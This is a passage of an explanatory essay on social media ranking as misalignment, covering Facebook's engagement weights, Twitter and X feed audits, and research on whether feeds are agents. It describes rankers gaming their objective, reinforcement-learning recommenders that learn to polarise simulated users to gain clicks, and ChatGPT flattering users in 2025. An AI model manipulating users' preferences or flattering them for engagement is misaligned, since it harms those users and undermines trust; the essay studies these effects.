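Other staff researched reshares and wrote in internal memos, quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". This correlation would hold to some extent on any network with a reshare button, but Facebook's ranking formula made it matter more because it gave up to 30 points for a reshare. A component of the formula called downstream MSI also raised posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on.

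Publishers and politicians changed what they wrote. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and said it had made the change because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but that "you use what works". Facebook's researchers recorded these accounts in April 2019, along with similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

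Parties have reasons to blame a platform for their own nastiness, so their testimony is weaker evidence than a count of their posts would be. Evidence from the risk consultancy Constella Intelligence is weaker still. The firm found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the Catalan independence crisis of autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier whatever ranking formula Facebook used.

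MSI also achieved some of what Facebook had hoped for. According to one internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved.

### What executives did with the findings

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Later that year staff circulated proposals to cut the value of several emoji reactions, but someone stopped the worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member wrote afterwards that "the voice of caution won out" because the company preferred not to distinguish between emotions.

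Tests then showed that weakening downstream MSI for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other kinds of content. By her account of the meeting, he was open to testing the idea but doubted that Facebook could apply it broadly, and "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". An undated internal Facebook plan argued for removing the downstream share score from all content, because the software for recognising political posts missed too many of them in countries at risk of violence and a fix limited to political posts would miss them too.

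Facebook also made other changes in 2020. It cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5, as Narayanan reports in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and cut emoji reactions to 1.5. In September it set the angry reaction to zero, raised "love" and "sad" to 2, and stopped counting one-character comments. Metz quotes a July document in which staff describe asking the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 for anger would be "more externally defendable". Public criticism evidently influenced the anger weight, along with the research.

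The cut to zero also gives the best evidence of the weight's effect. Afterward, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change, according to documents that Merrill and Oremus read. Executives had put off changes of this kind for more than a year.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone rejected a broader accusation than the one in the memos. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," he told the *Journal*, adding that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. According to the memos, the ranking made the platform angrier and gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier things. Both could be true even if no voter's opinions changed. Research done with Meta during the 2020 US election is consistent with this. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta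 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists a paper in *Science* whose title reports that reshares amplify political news but "do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions".

### A family photograph against a divisive article

Narayanan drew on the leaked documents and Facebook's public descriptions to piece together how the feed used these points. The score, like X's, was a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, and the software then adjusted it for how close the user was to the person posting.

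This example uses invented probabilities to score two posts for one viewer under the 2018 and 2020 weights. One is a friend's family photograph and the other is a divisive news article that another friend has reshared. The viewer has a 10% chance of liking the photograph, a 1% chance of commenting on it and a 0.1% chance of resharing it. For the article, the chances are 3%, 2% and 2%. The 2018 calculation assumes that every comment and reshare is significant and so worth 30 points. The 2020 calculation gives a reshare 1.5 points and a comment 15, which even a one-word comment earned until September 2020.

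| Action | 2018 weight | Photograph | Article | 2020 weight | Photograph | Article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.03 |
| Comment | 30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.150 | 0.30 |
| Reshare | 30 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.0015 | 0.03 |
| Score | | 0.43 | 1.23 | | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Under the 2018 weights, the article scores nearly three times as much as the photograph. Half of the article's score comes from reshares, but it would still lead by 0.63 to 0.40 if reshares were removed from the formula. The article also leads under the 2020 weights, though by less. Comments supply more than four-fifths of its score under those weights, and the photograph would come first only if a comment were worth less than about 4.15 points. If longer comments had kept their old value of 30 in 2020, the article would lead by 0.66 to 0.40.

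If the article had come directly from a stranger, with a closeness multiplier of 0.3, its 2018 score would have been 0.37 and the photograph would have ranked first. Facebook's rule favouring friends could therefore work as intended when a stranger posted the article. But if the software treated a friend who reshared the article as the one posting it, the rule did little to lower its score. That helps to explain why staff concentrated on long chains of reshares.

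Narayanan suspected that the 2020 repair backfired because of the weights shown in the table. Reshares now counted for almost nothing and comments still counted for a lot, so posts that provoked comments may have done better than before relative to other posts. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), a study of a large set of links shared on the platform, lends this some support. It found that comments followed a strongly U-shaped pattern, with more for sources at the extremes, while reshares showed little of this pattern. The study suggests, but does not establish, that cutting the reshare weight while keeping the comment weight favoured extreme and low-quality sources.

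### How much control engineers have

Narayanan argues from this history that engineers have very little control over the effects of a recommendation algorithm, and he compares their work to playing Whac-a-Mole with their hands tied. The learned model does most of the ranking, and staff steer it with a handful of weights that apply equally to jokes, health advice and political speech. Changing one weight alters the relative value of all the others, and people who post for a living respond to the new values.

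He adds that the engineers limited their own control over the system because they wanted it to be neutral about content and trusted the data over their own judgement of what people ought to see. In early 2021 Facebook trained a model to recognise posts that users in surveys had called "bad for the world", and demoted them. The model suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version.

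The same records contain evidence against the strongest form of his view. Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero and weakening downstream MSI for political and health posts both had the effects their supporters had predicted. Facebook has also shown that it can change the visibility of a whole category of content when it decides to. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. To separate the algorithm's effect from other causes, it checked whether the publishers were posting less and whether reactions to non-news posts had also changed. Engineers could not foresee everything a weight would do, but by 2020 they had tested remedies, and executives decided whether to use them.

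Facebook also caused some of the unpredictability itself. It tended to put very high weights on new features so that people would adopt them, and a live video could count for up to 600 times its normal weight. Facebook set no upper limit on a post's total score. Most posts scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and those stayed at the top of the feed even after the moderation system halved their scores to demote them.

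YouTube had earlier dealt with a similar problem by changing its proxy from clicks to watch time, after misleading and sexualised thumbnails had become widespread. Suppose 10% of people who see a misleading thumbnail click on it and watch for 20 seconds on average, while 4% of those who see an honest one click and watch for five minutes. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first. Ranking by expected watch time puts the honest video first, because it averages 12 seconds per person shown the thumbnail (0.04 × 300), compared with 2 seconds for the misleading one (0.10 × 20). The new measure defeats that particular trick, but it doesn't measure whether viewers were glad they watched or regretted it.

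YouTube's change was easier than Facebook's would have been. Viewers who click and leave at once are of little use to advertisers, so better thumbnails served the business as well as the audience. Facebook had less business reason to change, because angry commenters are still active users.

### Where the comparison with specification gaming holds

The comparison works only if Facebook wanted something besides a higher score. Zuckerberg's announcement is weak evidence of that on its own, since companies tend to describe their plans favourably. The design is better evidence, because staff asked tens of thousands of people what they found meaningful and built in a multiplier for closeness between users. Narayanan points out that a model built purely for engagement would not need this multiplier, because it would learn from the data how much each user engages with friends. He reads the multiplier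 as an attempt to favour friends and family even if this somewhat reduced short-term engagement.

Facebook sincerely wanted closer friendships, but it also wanted more comments. Quarrels worked against the first aim and served the second. If Facebook had wanted only more comments, angry ones would have satisfied it, and there would have been nothing to game. The robot arm's designers, by contrast, had no use for a flipped brick. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told the *Journal* that the company had hoped prioritizing engagement would bring people together, but that the platform had grown too complex for it to understand how the change might backfire. On his account, the company made an honest mistake about what comments measure.

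It is harder to say who did the gaming. The ranking software put existing posts with high predicted scores first, and many of them were divisive. Like the arm, it met its objective as written but defeated part of the purpose, whether or not such software counts as an agent. Unlike the arm, it was also given material made to suit its objective. Publishers and political parties noticed which posts were succeeding and made more like them, an example of Goodhart's law operating through people's behavior. Most of them broke no rule, and some disliked what they were doing. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". People who padded posts with one-character comments, however, were plainly misusing the system. The published documents do not show how much of the increase in anger on the feed came from the software's selection of posts and how much came from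 changes in what people wrote.

The comparison with specification gaming weakens further over time. Researchers who see a robot arm flipping bricks rewrite the reward, because the behaviour is useless to them. Facebook's staff described the problem in November 2018 and had tested a partial remedy by the spring of 2020, but Zuckerberg declined to extend it if doing so would lower the MSI score. After that, the gap between the score and its purpose no longer explained why the feed worked as it did. In that decision, Zuckerberg put the score ahead of its purpose, and Facebook tolerated the spread of harmful reshares in the categories the remedy did not cover.

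Tolerating the outcome is still different from wanting it. When Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, user activity held steady, so the business did not rely on at least this part of the hostility. Executives could have learned that earlier by running the test. The case of the high weight on comments is less clear. Staff left it in place in 2020 while cutting the other weights, and Narayanan thinks only further internal documents could show whether that choice also backfired.

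## Whose objectives a feed can be misaligned with

A feed is misaligned with a party when what it does differs from what that party wants of it. That party may be the engineers, the company, the user acting on impulse, the same user on reflection, or society, and a feed can be misaligned with some of them and not others. In 2020, for example, Mark Zuckerberg and some Facebook researchers wanted different things from the company's feed, so the same ranking could satisfy him but not them.

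Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a tweet quoted by an essay on jasmi.news that "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs", but he did not specify whose objectives they were misaligned with. He went into more detail in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that feeds "clearly understand your short-term preferences" but keep people scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preference. He gave this as an example of AI that does not act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term".

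On this account, a feed serves the user's impulses extremely well. Altman's remark is true only if the feed is judged by what the user would want on reflection, or by what is good for society. He treats these two standards as one, although they can conflict. Someone might decide after careful thought that they want a feed full of jokes about the other political party, and their neighbours might still be better off without it. The remark also leaves out the company. If its executives wanted a feed that keeps people scrolling and got one, the feed is aligned with their objectives.

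Altman has felt the conflict between impulse and reflection himself. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said he got "addicted" to the app while researching it for Sora, OpenAI's own video product, and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday.

AI alignment researchers also have to specify whose objectives they mean. The essay on jasmi.news quotes Paul Christiano, who pioneered the alignment of language models at OpenAI. He calls an AI aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". According to the essay, humanity disagrees too much to be H, so in practice H usually means the developers. If H is the company that runs a feed, the feed could count as aligned when it raises the company's revenue.

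### When more viewing makes a user worse off

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan built a mathematical model of users whose impulses and considered wishes differ. They borrowed the psychological terms system 1, for fast, impulsive thinking, and system 2, for slow, deliberate thinking. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) generalizes this model. In its version, system 2 decides whether to start watching, and system 1 decides how long to continue. In the special case that matches the earlier model, the user stops with the same probability α after each step, and so watches for 1/α steps on average.

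Suppose a cyclist opens a video app that can show her one of three kinds of one-minute clip. On reflection, she values a repair tutorial at 3 points, a clip of cyclists arguing with drivers at 1.2, and crash footage at 0.9. Watching any of them also subtracts 1 point, because she could have spent the minute riding. The numbers are invented.

| Clips | Chance of stopping after each minute | Average viewing | Net value per minute | Net value of session |
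|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair tutorials | 0.20 | 5 minutes | 2.0 | 10 |
| Arguments with drivers | 0.05 | 20 minutes | 0.2 | 4 |
| Crash footage | 0.025 | 40 minutes | −0.1 | −4 |

Software that maximises viewing time will offer her the arguments. She accepts, because a session worth 4 points is better than nothing, and watches for four times as long as she would have watched the tutorials. She gets less than half the welfare the tutorials would have given her. The crash footage would hold her longest, but she never starts it because she knows she would regret it, so it adds no viewing time.

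The software cannot detect its mistake from viewing time alone, because a second cyclist might also watch the arguments for 20 minutes and love them. What one person wants can also vary with the occasion. In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. In the evening, the same person may want to hear only that singer.

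The first cyclist could retrain the feed by refusing the arguments often enough to make them less profitable than the tutorials, which means accepting them less than a quarter of the time (0.05 ÷ 0.20). With each refusal, she loses the 4 points she would have gained that day. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead benefit from this, and that the feed in effect trains the others to suit its own objective. Users need considerably less foresight if they can send a signal that takes a little extra effort, such as clicking a button that does nothing else for them. X's "not interested" option is roughly such a signal.

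The five parties can now judge the feed of arguments.

| Party | What the party wants | Is the feed misaligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who encoded viewing time | The longest viewing | No |
| Company paid for advertisements | Long viewing and a user who returns | No, as long as she returns |
| The cyclist's impulses | Another argument | No |
| The cyclist on reflection | Tutorials | Yes |
| Society | Perhaps calmer roads | Depends on how the clips affect her and other viewers |

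The first row assumes that the engineers want only what they encoded, but they may want more. In 2018, for example, a Facebook researcher wrote that the company's ranking incentives did not fit its mission.

The model assumes that a deliberate self exists with stable values, which a survey may or may not discover. That assumption favors the company's critics. The model also assumes that people open apps deliberately, which favors the company. If the cyclist opens the app out of habit, the software can show her crash footage for 40 minutes and leave her worse off than if she had never installed it.

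### What Twitter users said about their feeds

To find out whether real feeds behave like the one in the model, researchers need to know both what users did and what they wanted. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that collected both kinds of data from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each user installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them, while hiding the page so they could not see it yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about every tweet.

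Comparing the feed with tweets from followed accounts matters because a user who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any order. Twitter's software might also pick angrier tweets because users prefer them but have no way to ask for them. The participants' survey answers can be used to test this.

Twitter's ranking selected angrier tweets than those in the chronological set. Expressed anger was 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings usually vary) higher overall, and 0.75 higher among political tweets. Hostility towards the author's political opponents was 0.24 standard deviations higher. Anger appeared in 62% of the political tweets the ranking picked, against 52% in the chronological set, and hostility towards opponents appeared in 46%, against 38%. The ranked tweets also made readers feel worse about the other political side, but readers reported more happiness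 as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety.

When the researchers asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these, the ranked set scored 0.06 standard deviations higher overall but 0.18 lower on political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, so the extra time came with almost no overall gain in showing users what they said they wanted. This supports Altman's remark for political posts, but hardly for the rest of the feed.

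Survey answers are also open to doubt. Economists have traditionally trusted them less than choices, partly because respondents may say what they think sounds respectable. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the audit captured only one moment. Still, participants rated tweets individually without knowing which set each came from, so a general wish to look respectable could not easily have lowered the ratings of only the ranked political tweets, unless participants gave low ratings to angry tweets they secretly enjoyed.

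Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The new feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed can therefore move closer to what each user wants while doing little for the social goal of getting opposing groups to hear each other.

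The result may be partly due to the small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had chosen. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more of them. In a variation, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by preferring the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side. Users wanted many tweets equally, so the ranking could be adjusted for another aim with little loss to them.

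### Users' values and X's feed

The audit asked about single tweets, while *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) asked people what they care about in life. The study recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants rated 19 basic values from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A browser extension collected their "For You" feeds and the posts from accounts they followed, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

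The researchers worked out which values made a followed account's post more likely to appear in "For You", and compared the order of those values with each user's own. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. The average correlation between users' values and those in the posts of accounts they followed was 0.30, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. For the values that X's ranking favoured, the average was −0.15, so the ranking had turned a modest match into a slight mismatch.

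The participants' own reactions suggest a reason.

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X's ranking favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted what fitted their values, but often replied to argue. Replies were only 6.8% of reactions, yet the code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues propose a loop in which users, especially Democrats, reply to posts they object to, and X's software treats the replies as interest and shows them more such posts. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, goes too far in reporting that users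 are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because likes and reposts show the opposite pattern and far outnumber replies.

The explanation rests on little data. The researchers had 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, so if replies made up 6.8% of these, there were about 65. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the loop causally. The evidence for a difference between the parties is stronger, because the difference reappeared in a second, preregistered study, where the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The description "misaligned with its users" therefore fit only the Democrats in that study.

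Some of the same researchers also let people choose which values their feeds should promote. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the resulting order of posts with the engagement ranking. They found almost no relation on average (0.06 on a similar scale from −1 to 1), but individual comparisons ranged from −0.57 to 0.67. An engagement ranking is therefore sometimes close to what a person would choose and sometimes tends toward the reverse.

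X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, accepted part of the explanation. In a post quoted by 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the software's prediction of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts written to provoke anger), and that the company had been aware of it. He added that a month earlier X had multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This is an executive's account of his own work, but if it is right, X could control the amount of ragebait, and it tolerated the ragebait while its staff knew about the problem and left the weights alone.

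### Systems that perform as designed

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, calls this pattern functional misalignment, a structural mismatch between what a system optimises and "what people want, need or value". Lerman stresses that such systems "perform as designed". They may predict clicks and viewing time very well and still leave users worse off, because what people do is a poor guide to what matters to them.

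Lerman gives three causes. First, software can record only behaviour, and quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so training favours them. Second, the software's choices affect what people do next, which becomes new training data. Third, among millions of users, these feedback loops can add up to patterns, such as polarisation, that don't appear in any single prediction.

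The emphasis on quick reactions fits the cyclist better than it fits X. A like takes less time and thought than a reply, but in Epstein and colleagues' data, likes matched people's values and replies did not. Facebook made a related assumption when it gave emoji reactions extra points because they took an extra step. People may put in more effort because they are angrier, so designers cannot identify users' considered wishes just by counting slower actions.

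Lerman's definition is also broad, because what people want, need and value can differ, and her examples include harm to users and to society. She calls the mismatch "functional, not intended", but whether it is intended depends on what the people in charge knew and were counting on, which cannot be inferred from the software's design. She notes that researchers still dispute how far social media causes the mental health problems she discusses.

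The most useful part of the idea is that it separates whether a system works from whether it serves its users. A company has a failure of control when its system does something the company does not want and cannot prevent. It has a conflict of interest with its users when the system does what the company wants at their expense. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving to the ranked feed raised engagement, which is what X, a business that sells attention, was paying its engineers to produce.

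This makes feeds an awkward example for Altman's purpose. He mentioned them when discussing a solution to the alignment problem, by which he meant a reliable guarantee that AI systems pursue what people collectively want. A technique that made software do exactly what its owner asked would fix a failure of control, but a company whose revenue depends on long scrolling would use it to make people scroll longer. Users would benefit only if something else, such as competition, law or its managers' conscience, gave the company a reason to ask for something different.

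The essay on jasmi.news makes the same point about a chatbot. In April 2025, users noticed that a version of ChatGPT had begun to praise even absurd business ideas. OpenAI was able to make the model less flattering and eventually did. According to the essay, the conflict was between safety and product goals, and between the answers people say they want and the ones they reward with a thumbs up.

### Whether companies lose when users regret their time

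Companies can reply that a user who regrets an evening on an app may not come back, so a feed that works against what users want on reflection should eventually work against what the company wants too. Altman deleted TikTok, for example, and the crash footage in the cyclist's case earned the platform nothing.

The best experimental support comes from *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. It compared recommendations for what people actually wanted, such as a sensational opinion piece, with recommendations for what they would ideally want, such as even-handed political reporting. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Managers who judged the recommendations by clicks would therefore have chosen the worse product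 for their own service.

Platforms report something similar. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, 18 experts from seven large content platforms agreed that ranking partly by users' survey answers can improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Milli and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers moved hostile political posts down people's Twitter feeds and found no fall in likes or shares. Facebook had the same experience when it stopped counting angry reactions. In such cases a better feed does the company little harm, and leaving the feed unchanged looks more like oversight or indifference than a conflict of interest.

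There is also evidence against the reply. Twitter's ranked feed kept people on the platform for longer even though they hardly preferred it, and when Facebook demoted posts that users had called bad for the world, people opened the app less often and the company weakened the change. The experts' agreement is second-hand evidence from people in the industry. The platforms that use surveys still rank mainly by engagement, partly because few users answer surveys and their answers are hard to predict, and partly because advertisers pay for users' current attention. Users' willingness to pay matters less to a service that charges them nothing, and people who say they are less inclined to return may return anyway.

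A company that tests a feed change for a few weeks will measure the extra scrolling but miss the users who leave two years later. If many such users leave, the feed is misaligned with the company's objectives as well as the users', and better measurement should be enough to persuade executives to change it. But people who regret the time they spend scrolling may stay because their friends are on the platform and the alternatives have similar feeds. In that case, better measurement would only confirm to executives that the feed is good for business.

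## Whether a platform is an agent

Executives who keep a feed because it is good for business are pursuing a goal. Users often talk as if the feed had goals too, saying that it wants to keep them scrolling or is trying to make them angry. If some part of a platform literally has a goal, it will probably find a new way to reach it when someone blocks the old one. If this is only a figure of speech, the goals belong to the people who built the feed or use it.

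Whether a platform is an agent depends on what "the platform" means. It could mean a scoring formula with fixed weights, a ranking model that engineers retrain every day on the results of its own rankings, or a ranker trained to raise engagement over months. It could also mean the company, or the company, its software, and all its users together.

### Three accounts of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something is an agent if treating it as one is a good way to predict what it will do. An observer who takes this "intentional stance" assumes the thing is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. This works well for a chess program, since an opponent who has never seen the code can predict that it will rescue a threatened queen. It adds nothing for an alarm clock, because anyone who knows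 the setting already knows when it will ring.

But some things look purposeful by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. An observer who considers only what the rock does could say it aims to stop the water. The paper therefore proposes a causal test of whether a system would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive, so only the firm is an agent.

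Their main illustration is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. Its probability of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left. These figures swap if an experimenter puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9. A mouse that learns of the change and starts choosing left passes the test.

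In the formal version, the response must also disappear when the action no longer affects anything. If the mouse's choices did not affect where it ended up, it would have no reason to adjust them to where the cheese was. If it still adjusted them, something other than the pursuit of cheese would explain this.

The result can also depend on whether the observer includes the process that made the system. Suppose a heater starts to cool the room instead of warming it. The thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together pass.

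Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a third account in their 2011 book *Group Agency* to show that organisations can be agents. They set three conditions, which according to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) are each necessary and together sufficient. An agent must have representational states, such as beliefs, and motivational states, such as desires or preferences, and it must be able to process the two and act on them. Pauer-Studer (2014) describes this as a functionalist account, meaning that an agent is defined by how it turns such states into actions. What the states are made of does not matter, so a company's adopted targets could count as preferences.

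### A fixed formula and a model retrained every day

If X froze both the weights in its published score and the model that supplies the probabilities, someone who could not see the code might still find it useful to say that the feed likes replies. But anyone with the weights and the model could calculate the ranking exactly, so that description would tell them nothing more.

The causal test gives a clearer answer, because the frozen formula would go on rewarding predicted replies even if every reply began to drive its writer off the platform. Nothing in it responds to the effects of its rankings. List and Pettit's conditions are easier for it to meet, since the probabilities work a little like beliefs and the weights a little like preferences, and the software combines them to choose posts. But the weights reflect what X's staff wanted, and only the staff would change them if replies became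 harmful. The agents are therefore the people who tune the formula, which is a tool like the thermostat.

With daily retraining, the ranking adjusts automatically to what users do. If users begin to skip videos of quarrels, the next day's model predicts less viewing for such videos and ranks them lower. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which other researchers had suggested rewarding a ranker for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for real clicks, so that the ranker would gain nothing by altering the user. They point out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks, so a change in how posts influence people would change the data, then the predictions and finally the ranking. They conclude that the system can be seen as influencing people in a goal-directed way.

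This seems too strong for the simplest retrained rankers. Suppose the app began to ignore the ranking and showed posts in random order. The model would still learn from the clicks and keep revising a ranking that no longer affected anyone. By Kenton and colleagues' own further condition, such a model is tracking its users, as a weather forecast tracks the weather. It also has a short horizon, because its training rewards it for predicting the next click, not for making the same person click more next month.

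Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, show how a system can come to act beyond such a horizon. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. They call the second auto-induced distributional shift, because the software changes the population its own data come from.

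They say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would tend to pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and is hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For a ranker trained only on immediate clicks, the incentive to change users is present but normally hidden.

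In one of their tests, software played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. Software trained only to maximize its score in the current round should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it mostly didn't. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the software often learned to cooperate, although the reward for each round had not changed. Copies that happened to cooperate scored higher in later rounds, so the selection step kept them.

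The researchers also simulated a news service in which showing an article raises a reader's interest in its topic, and readers drift away if the top article does not suit them. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and typically ended up as a single type. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built these changes into the simulation, and what they found is that the outer loop increased them.

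Platforms also have an outer loop when engineers run several versions of a ranker on different groups of users for weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. A version that happened to make using the platform more of a habit would have an advantage, even if each model had learned only to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of effect with context swapping, which rotates the learners among environments so that none benefits from the changes it caused. A platform would do this by moving each version of the ranker from one group of users to another. Context swapping largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the simulated news service.

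A model retrained every day is therefore a borderline case. By itself, it adapts to its users more than it pursues a goal. When engineers select versions by their long-run results, the model becomes part of a system that passes the causal test, although the engineers do much of the goal-seeking in that system.

### How a ranker could gain by changing its users

Some companies, including YouTube and Meta, have experimented with rankers trained by reinforcement learning to raise engagement over a longer period. Such a ranker can get a higher reward by showing items that draw fewer clicks now but lead to more later.

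Suppose a ranker will recommend 30 political posts to a woman who clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. If it shows her only left-wing posts, the expected total is 12 clicks. Now suppose that right-wing posts annoy her and make her more loyal to her own side, and that after eight of them she clicks on 70% of left-wing posts. The eight right-wing posts bring 0.8 expected clicks and 22 left-wing posts then bring 15.4, for a total of 16.2. A ranker that maximised the next click would never show her the right-wing posts, because each is less likely to get a click than a left-wing one. With these invented numbers, showing the eight right-wing posts first increases total clicks only if the ranker has more than 16 posts to show.

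*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) calls this user tampering and analyses it with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show how a system's decisions affect its reward. The diagram includes the user's interests, which the software cannot observe directly. In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The software has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

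The diagram has two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward:

- recommendation → recorded clicks → reward
- recommendation → the user's interests → later clicks → later reward

Designers want the ranker to use the first path, finding posts that suit the user as she is. In the second path, the ranker changes the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the ranker can affect the user's interests and would get more reward by doing so. A ranker "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations never changed anyone's interests. This is close to Kenton and colleagues' causal test, but it covers only one effect of the ranker's actions, the effect on what users want.

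Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a ranker to see whether it would exploit tampering. They used Q-learning, a standard method in which software learns the long-run value of each action in each situation. The ranker made 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, who ranged from strongly left to strongly right, and chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The researchers programmed partisan users to become more likely to click on their own side's posts after seeing posts from the opposing side. They based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

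With left-leaning users, the trained ranker spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. It then showed mainly left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-leaning users and did not try to polarise the centrist user, whose interests it could not change. The same phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in its training.

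A cruder strategy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Training repeatedly produced tampering even though it earned little more than this strategy, and Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a reason for concern. The small difference also suggests that designers might be able to rule out tampering without losing much reward, at least in an environment this simple.

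Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to be offered. They made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a ranker could gain by moving users towards those tastes. They compared a ranker trained for the user's next choice with one trained for the long run. They judged each ranker's recommendations by the tastes users had at the start and by those they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

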